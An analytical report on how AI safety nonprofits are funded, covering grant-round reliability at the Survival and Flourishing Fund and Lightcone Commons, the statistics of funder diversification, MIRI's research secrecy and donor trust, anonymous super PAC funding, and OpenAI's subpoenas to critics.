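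A funder can also withdraw support while it still has plenty of money. In 2024 Good Ventures, whose grants Open Philanthropy recommended, stopped funding several kinds of work, including the rationality community around the LessWrong forum, Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to school pupils, and research on whether AI systems could be sentient. A group that did good work could still lose its main funder because it fell into one of these categories.

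One of that year's grant evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund guessed that these groups could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. The groups also faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher, so each extra dollar given to them had to do that much more good to win support. The fund distributed about $20 million, well above the $5–15 million it had estimated, but could not fill all the funding gaps.

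MIRI has long had close ties to the rationality community, and Moskovitz personally gave it $10 million less than two years later. Donors can therefore come back, or stop funding an organisation through one route and fund it through another. But this only helps an organisation with enough reserves to last until the money arrives. A group with enough money for only six months would have had to dismiss staff long before Moskovitz's gift.

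The Survival and Flourishing Fund became harder to predict in 2026, even though it had much more money. It recommended $63 million in its main round, more than twice the top of its estimate. Applicants who met the 22 April deadline had to wait until 30 September for the announcement. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by an evaluator, complains that facts and plans change over five months, and that some projects cannot start or expand without at least a year's funding.

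The same critic says the fund asked evaluators to spend one hour scoring their interest in 150–200 applications, which would leave 18–24 seconds each. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications. It also pointed to "speculation grants", faster awards that around 40 people can make from their own budgets. Those people approved more than $8 million in April and May, which reduced the danger of waiting for the main round.

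Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator for the fund four times, thought the criticisms were valid but still viewed it positively overall. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026), he says the round had over 200 applications, so many that the process was breaking down.

SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that Survival and Flourishing Corp can refuse to handle a grant that the evaluators recommended if it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. The company first told evaluators that its panel of outside organisations could approve or veto grants, then said this was a mistake, and its chief executive took responsibility for the confusion. An applicant judging its chances would have been wrong about who made the final decision.

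The company expects to refuse more grants if AI causes more disorder, because it thinks more AI-related projects would then carry serious risks. The fund could therefore be less reliable for a campaign group just after an alarming incident, when the group most wants to expand.

Even a public announcement did not guarantee payment. On 3 October, three days after publishing the results, the fund withdrew its grant recommendation for one researcher because of public statements it found objectionable, according to Manifund. It had already paid an earlier speculation grant but said the funders would not pay the rest. The published total for the round fell by about $1.4 million in two weeks, so a cautious grantee would wait for the money before signing employment contracts.

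An organisation's grant can also depend on very few evaluators. In 2025 the three people on the fund's Freedom track accounted for $1,561,000 (97%) of the $1,607,000 recommended to MIRI. Two of the six evaluators on the Main track were MIRI's chief executive and its president, who presumably could not back their own organisation. If three different people had served on the Freedom track, MIRI might have received very little, even though the fund as a whole gave far more than it had estimated.

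### How much safer are several funders than one?

More funders should make income steadier, because one may give more in a year when another gives less. Suppose an organisation has n funders who decide independently, and each gives μ a year on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of σ. The organisation's total income then averages nμ, with a standard deviation of σ√n. Its relative spread is σ/(μ√n), so halving it takes four times as many funders.

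Adding funders reduces the relative spread less when their gifts rise and fall together. If ρ is the correlation between any two funders' gifts, the relative spread becomes (σ/μ) × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). As n grows, this falls towards (σ/μ)√ρ but not below it.

The table shows how much total income typically varies for a hypothetical research group that raises $4 million in an average year, if each funder's gift has a spread of 50%.

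| Equal funders | Independent funders | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, or $2.0 million | 50%, or $2.0 million |
| 4 | 25%, or $1.0 million | 33%, or $1.3 million |
| 16 | 12.5%, or $0.5 million | 27%, or $1.1 million |
| 100 | 5%, or $0.2 million | 25%, or $1.0 million |

When funders tend to raise or cut their giving together, most of the reduction in the spread of an organisation's funding comes from going from one funder to four. Adding another 96 reduces the spread by only eight more percentage points, and staff have to correspond with all of them.

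Funders also give less protection when they contribute unequal amounts. If one of four independent funders provides 70% of the income and the others provide 10% each, the spread is 36% instead of 25%. MIRI's 350 donors gave unequal amounts, and the same deadline, donation match and cryptocurrency market affected many of them, so they offered far less protection than 350 equal and independent donors would have.

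The risk of losing all funding depends even more on whether a single event could hit every funder. If each of four funders has an independent 10% chance of leaving in a year, the organisation has a 34% chance of losing at least one and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all four. If there is also a 2% chance of a crash that ruins all four, the chance of losing them all is about 200 times higher.

An AI safety organisation can have several grants that come from the same few fortunes. Moskovitz supplies most of Coefficient's money, and he and Tallinn both back the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. A research group that applies separately to all three and gets grants from each still depends heavily on two people. FAR.AI's funders are somewhat more varied, since they include Schmidt Sciences and a university research centre. But Eric Schmidt made his fortune at Google, so a fall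 in technology shares could still hurt several of its funders at once.

Research on ordinary nonprofits modestly supports having several sources of income. *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (Carroll and Stater, 2009) found that American nonprofits with more varied income had less volatile revenue. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (Hung and Hager, 2019), a meta-analysis, found a small positive average association between varied income and financial health. Financial health may also lead to more varied income, because a healthy organisation can afford to develop new sources.

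Concentrated income seems to help nonprofits grow. In *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (2007), Foster and Fine studied 144 American nonprofits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in yearly revenue. Most had raised the bulk of their money from one type of source, such as government or corporations. Specialising may have let them learn what that kind of funder wanted. But the study included only successes, so it cannot show how many organisations did the same and failed.

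These studies mostly count types of income, such as donations, fees and investment returns. By that measure, the income of an AI safety nonprofit funded entirely by gifts is equally concentrated whether it has one donor or 10,000. The research is therefore of little use in choosing between Coefficient and a public appeal. It does suggest that earning some money from training or testing would make the nonprofit more secure.

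### Reserves, long grants and regular donations

Reserves protect an organisation against almost any loss of income, including one that affects all funders at once. They also let it refuse a grant with unwelcome conditions. But money held in reserve isn't funding current work, which is hard to defend if the next few years matter most. A donor who compares urgent needs may also give less to a group that can cover three years of expenses than to one that can cover three months.

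Multi-year unrestricted grants give similar protection without requiring the organisation to save first. BlueDot's three-year grant from Coefficient, for example, averages about $8.5 million a year, and BlueDot can plan salaries around it. The risk is that all the money stops at once when the grant ends. A group with three equal grants that expire in different years would lose only a third of its income if one funder declined to renew, and would know the date in advance. A promised grant can still disappear if the funder fails, as happened to FTX's grantees.

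An endowment is a fund that an organisation invests permanently, spending only part of it each year. It comes closest to Sastry's hope of keeping MIRI secure forever, but few AI safety groups could afford one. MIRI would need a $200 million endowment to cover its $8 million annual budget by spending 4% a year. If it spent the $200 million directly, the money would cover 25 years of work. A group that expects AI to transform the world within a decade has little reason to prefer the endowment. Large technology companies also make up much of the stock market, so the endowment could shrink just as donors became poorer.

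Recurring donations are much easier to start. If 500 people each give $50 a month, an organisation receives $300,000 a year and can see early when support begins to fall. But some donors will cancel. If 20% leave each year, only 256 of the original 500 will remain after three years, and the organisation will need about 100 new monthly donors a year to keep the total at 500. Matching grants do little for such donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund matches only the part of a long-term pledge that arrives before the deadline.

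### Faster pooled rounds

Organisations also need smaller reserves if funders decide more often. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, initially planned a round every three months. A group that just missed a deadline would wait about five months for a decision, including two months of evaluation. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it would wait about 17 months if the next yearly round followed the same timetable. A group that spends $100,000 a month would therefore need about $500,000 to survive the wait at Lightcone Commons and $1.7 million at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

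The platform now aims for monthly rounds, and Habryka hopes to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks in early 2027. It also lets funders give trusted people budgets for immediate grants. If a trusted person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 awarded to that project in the next round goes back into the same budget. They can therefore rescue a promising group early without permanently using up money meant for other emergencies.

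*Lightcone Commons* has rules that should make its awards more dependable. Funders can change their minds until a round ends, but once they lock in their choices they must pay within two months or face a permanent ban. One funder cannot veto another's grant. The platform can still refuse to process a payment, but the funder can then send the money directly.

The platform has little track record so far. It expected to announce its first recommendations around 23 October 2026 but had published no results by 1 November, according to Manifund. By then, at least one applicant, the prediction website Manifold Markets, had said it would receive $275,000. The round is about $45 million, much larger than the original estimate of $15–25 million.

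More frequent funding rounds do not necessarily mean more independent funders. Tallinn made his $10 million conditional on another $10 million from others, so applicants could have lost his money too if the others had not given. Mowshowitz evaluates for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Soares evaluated for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and now does so for Lightcone Commons. An applicant whose work they dislike could do badly in both.

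### What suits a research group, and what suits a campaign?

A small research group should rely mainly on multi-year unrestricted grants, ideally from two or three funders whose wealth comes from different sources. It competes for people who can find secure jobs elsewhere, and it cannot promise them a salary if it depends on a year-end appeal. It should also keep at least a year's spending in reserve, because losing one grant may remove a large part of its income. Frequent pooled funding rounds can cover the gap between grants.

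A public appeal is better as a supplement to other funding. A group that spends $3 million a year would need about 60 people giving as much as MIRI's average donor to raise a tenth of its budget from the public. The money could pay for one more researcher, and the appeal could bring the group to a large donor's attention, but few unknown institutes could count on raising that much every year.

A campaign group has more reason to build monthly donations. Foundations may dislike its tone or fear being linked with its supporters, while its members can give money, bring friends and turn up to protests. An incident that makes a cautious funder withdraw may also make the public give more, so the two sources can partly offset each other. The campaign still needs reserves, because public attention fades. If donations surge after an incident, it would be safer to hire on fixed-term contracts and save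 part of the money than to create permanent jobs that depend on another surge.

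## Can an organisation keep its research or its donors private and still raise money from the public?

MIRI raised nearly $1 million from the public just after announcing that it would keep most of its research private. Secretive organisations can therefore still raise money, but they have to rely on people who already trust them. Groups that keep their donors private face a different problem, because AI companies and politicians have begun to ask who funds their critics. To be secure, an organisation has to protect its confidential work, donors and legal standing as well as its income.

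### Why MIRI stopped publishing most of its research

In November 2018 MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results inside the organisation unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit from doing so. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) gave several reasons for the policy, only some of which concerned dangerous findings.

MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about concepts such as optimisation, and Soares could not tell where a clearer understanding would lead. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. That makes results more trustworthy but does not make computers faster, so MIRI could safely publish similar findings. It might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Publishing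 an insight like that could help companies build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. Since the consequences might take years to become clear, he favoured long delays before publication.

Soares also thought secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas they had not yet checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared outside. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only before releasing it more widely. The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own impressions, including his.

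The last reason was time. Soares believed that few outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas, and that MIRI would progress faster if it spent less effort on explanation. Sastry had advised nearly the opposite two years earlier.

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks for MIRI. It would be harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and attract funding, because prospective donors would see less of the work. He said these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and that it now seemed workable partly because money had become less of a constraint.

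### What donors had to take on trust

MIRI opened its yearly fundraiser four days after the announcement. It still told donors that it had added two research staff towards a goal of ten for 2018–2019, explained the main uncertainties in its budget, and listed recent public work from its older research programme.

Donors could not judge MIRI's new research. Soares guessed that most outsiders would consider it of academic interest only, and said the case for it rested on abstract arguments with few demonstrations. If MIRI published nothing, a donor could not tell whether it had found something dangerous, had not finished, or had failed.

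A reviewer who compared AI safety charities every year found private research very awkward to deal with. The reviewer did not want to tempt researchers into revealing dangerous results to win a grant, but funding people merely because they said their secret work was important would invite abuse. One solution was for major donors to read the research and vouch for it to everyone else, but the reviewer had not heard of MIRI having such an arrangement.

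The reviewer had donated to MIRI for many years and thought its work groundbreaking, but gave it nothing in 2018. The main reason was MIRI's lack of disclosure. A lesser reason was that it already had a large budget and about 18 months of expenses in reserve. The reviewer gave some of the money to a research centre at Berkeley instead. MIRI could easily survive the loss of one donor, but other donors relied on these reviews. Slate Star Codex's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* referred readers to them for advice on AI safety groups.

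The same reviewer argued that people who know new organisations well should fund them at first, and that less expert donors could take over once there was a record to examine. On that view, MIRI's policy put it in the same position as a new organisation, although it was 18 years old.

The public still gave to MIRI, which reported raising $946,981 from 345 donors (MIRI, 2018). That was well above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million. About as many people gave in 2025, after its leaders had written a bestseller.

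This is weak evidence that secrecy was harmless. Donors may have been responding to the three matching campaigns announced in MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), and many probably knew the staff or their earlier work. Unlike the 2017 fundraiser, this one also did not pass its final target. But cryptocurrency prices fell heavily during 2018, which could explain the weaker result even if MIRI's donors had no objection to the policy.

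### The dispute under MIRI's 2025 appeal

When MIRI posted its December 2025 appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. The critic accepted that withholding research might be reasonable when asking large private donors for money, but thought it a poor way to raise a lot of money from the public.

Even for projects too dangerous to describe, the critic thought MIRI could say roughly what kind of work each one was, how many hours it took and whether it was still running. MIRI could also mention any later effects it could trace to each project. None of this would normally reveal the idea.

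A MIRI employee replied that the critic had overestimated the role of secrecy. MIRI published some lists and budget breakdowns. It did not produce exhaustive ones because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one. Some donors are content to fund a team and its experiments, while others want to know in advance what their money will produce. The employee said MIRI was appealing only to the first group, and the second should give it less.

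The critic was not satisfied, because donors who back a team still need to know how good it is. The critic asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and which failures had been reasonable bets, and pointed out that other nonprofits also change their plans often and still have to answer such questions.

The employee personally considered MIRI's older mathematical research and the book clear successes, and thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee added that small, clear projects had worked out more often than large, vague ones, and that MIRI's private estimates of its chances of success seemed fairly accurate.

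That answer weakens part of MIRI's position. In a few paragraphs, MIRI gave donors more information about the team's record than a general request for trust would have, without revealing any dangerous research. The answer would have been more useful if it had included costs, since a failed project that used a tenth of the budget for one year is very different from one that used most of it for two. Nobody outside MIRI can check whether its estimates were accurate unless it publishes them.

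MIRI is right that a donor can sensibly fund people instead of a fixed plan. Having to make a detailed case for every experiment would push MIRI towards work that is easy to justify. That is a reason not to require predictions in advance, but a much weaker reason to withhold an account of finished projects. Donors who fund a team need that account more than donors who pay for a specific product.

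The results of the appeal fit the critic's distinction between public and private money. Most of the public's money came from returning donors, who had more reason to trust MIRI, and two large donors then gave far more. But by 2025 MIRI mostly did communications work and had far less secret research, so these figures are weak evidence of how a laboratory with a lot of confidential research would fare.

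### How political donors stay anonymous

Some organisations publish their work but keep their donors private. The arrangement is most controversial when the money pays for election campaigns.

A super PAC has to name anyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, while a 501(c)(4) nonprofit can usually keep its donors private. If someone gives $1 million to the nonprofit and the nonprofit gives $1 million to a super PAC, the super PAC names the nonprofit as its donor, and the public may never learn who the original donor was.

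Public First Action used this route, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* (April 2026). The group funds three super PACs, one nonpartisan, one Democratic and one Republican, and had given them at least $5.5 million by then. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, whose gift it could not spend on elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors. The group declined to discuss them.

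The restriction on Anthropic's money has less effect than it seems to. If that money pays for polling and salaries that Public First Action would otherwise have covered from other gifts, the group can spend those gifts on elections.

Voters have a strong claim to know who is trying to influence them, and this group asks AI companies to be more open. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, named all the donors to its own super PAC, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But it also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that keeps its donors private, although that group had not passed money to super PACs.

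Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 directly to one of the pro-safety super PACs, so his name appeared in its public filings. He told Transformer that Public First Action's arrangement seemed "pretty standard". It is common in Washington, but voters still can't easily see who is paying.

Fear of retaliation is a better argument for privacy. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of a civil rights organisation whose members had lost jobs and received threats after their names became known. An engineer at an AI company might reasonably worry about supporting a campaign that their employer opposes. The danger varies by employer, though. Two of the donors who gave openly to the super PACs worked at Anthropic, which wants stronger safety rules. A donor at OpenAI could face more hostility from colleagues.

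These arguments support different disclosure rules depending on what the money funds. Public First Action could keep donors' names private when they pay for research or education, and send super PACs only money from donors who agree to be named. A donor who feared exposure could still fund research or education, but could not pay anonymously for election advertising.

Anonymity does not seem to have stopped the group from raising money. It announced its $80 million total two months after Transformer's criticism. According to Hashim and Irwin, its opponents were struggling by the autumn, when Leading the Future reported no new donations for the quarter. As the pro-safety groups spend more, their undisclosed donors matter more to voters.

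### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A court can still order an organisation to disclose information it keeps from the public. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk. The recipients called them overly broad and saw them as intimidation.

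The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), he learned of OpenAI's subpoena in August, when his roommate texted that a man was at the door with legal documents. The demand included all the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. A large company can give such a demand to its legal department, but in a one-person organisation, answering it takes time away from the group's work.

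Johnston said that the subpoena also kept the group from getting insurance, because brokers refused to cover it after seeing news reports of the case, Futurism reported. The publicity therefore harmed the group before any court had found that it did anything wrong. Johnston suggested that making critics uninsurable could be a way to restrict their speech, but he had no proof that OpenAI intended this.

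OpenAI defended the subpoenas by saying the public should know whether its competitors were behind these groups. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said that Encode, an advocacy group that received a subpoena, had sided with Musk in the dispute, and that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest. When Encode's Nathan Calvin complained of being served at home, Kwon replied that using a sheriff was normal procedure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

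Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, later accused critics of dodging questions about their funding. She said in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the company wanted to know whether the critics' backers held shares in its rivals. One critic answered that OpenAI could not believe people simply cared about the issue. Johnston said his group had never taken money from Musk and would have told OpenAI so if asked.

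O'Leary's question is fair in this field, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and Musk once funded the Future of Life Institute. A list of major donors and their shares in AI companies would largely answer the question, so OpenAI did not need a small nonprofit's correspondence with journalists. Sources who expect a company to read their messages may stop sending them.

Groups that hope for money from the OpenAI Foundation have a further reason to be careful, because criticising OpenAI could lose them a grant as well as bring legal bills. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company, and that the subpoenas are among the things that have unsettled nonprofit leaders.

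### Did a few donors create public fear of AI?

Politicians have also used funding to question whether public concern is genuine. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, claimed a few donors had manufactured public distrust of the technology. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches groups that warn about AI. She had documented hundreds of organisations and traced more than $1 billion to a small circle that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy, which she called by far the largest donor, disputed the accusations.

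Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated, since Coefficient supplied most of it in 2025. People who hear the same warning from ten organisations may want to know that one foundation funds most of them, because shared funding can make a view look more common among experts than it is.

Sacks's conclusion does not follow from this. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release, then hardly changed for three years while funding for AI safety grew several times over. If donations had caused the concern, it should have kept rising. Early spending may have helped critics get their message into the news in 2023, but much of the later money has paid for technical research that few members of the public will read.

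Totals of this kind also keep growing. Techdirt's *2023* counted half a billion dollars since 2014, and Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 reached nearly $3 billion. The later total is plausible, since Manifund's totals for 2025 and 2026 add up to about $2.4 billion before any correction for double counting. But a single total cannot show how much of the money paid for persuasion. To show that, a map would have to separate research from advocacy and payments from promises, and count money only once when it passes through several funds.

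The Bull Moose Project published a much larger rival count, claiming that a network around Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a *New York Post* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The spending total includes more than $611 million in political donations, and nearly all the money given to candidates went to Democrats. It probably also includes money for causes unrelated to AI, because known AI safety grants come to far less than $5.9 billion. In the same article, the head of Build American AI, which does not name its own donors, complained about the "doomerism" ecosystem.

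The 2023 count drew on grant data that the funders had published. Organisations that disclose their grants are therefore easier for opponents to attack than groups with anonymous donors, whose funding is harder to trace. That gives funders a reason to publish less, although hiding the grants would make accusations of secret influence more believable.

### What small donors need to know

Small donors can learn a good deal from facts that reveal neither the research nor most donors' names:

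| What the organisation publishes | What a small donor can learn | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income, spending and reserves | How urgently it needs money | Individual salaries and gifts |
| Staff hours by broad type of work | Whether the work matches the appeal | The ideas and methods |
| Finished projects, with costs and outcomes | How often the team's bets succeed | Details of dangerous results |
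| Share of income from its largest donors | Whether one person could end its work | Names of donors who do not fund elections |
| Major donors' shares in AI companies | Possible conflicts of interest | Exact holdings and, usually, names |

Suppose a group reports that it spent 12,000 hours on an unpublished project and then abandoned it. A donor learns that the failed project took the work of nearly seven people for a year, without learning what the idea was. If knowing even the type of project would help a rival, the group could wait two or three years before reporting it.

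For current secret research, the best substitute for publication is a short, signed public judgement by an outside expert who has read the work. The expert should have no financial tie to the organisation and be free to say the research is poor. Donors must still trust the expert, but they can compare the expert's past judgements with what happened.

An organisation can also prove later what it predicted. Each January it could write down its projects and their chances of success, then publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. When it releases the document some years later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the predictions haven't changed. It should publish only one hash a year, because otherwise it could prepare several sets of predictions and reveal only the most accurate.
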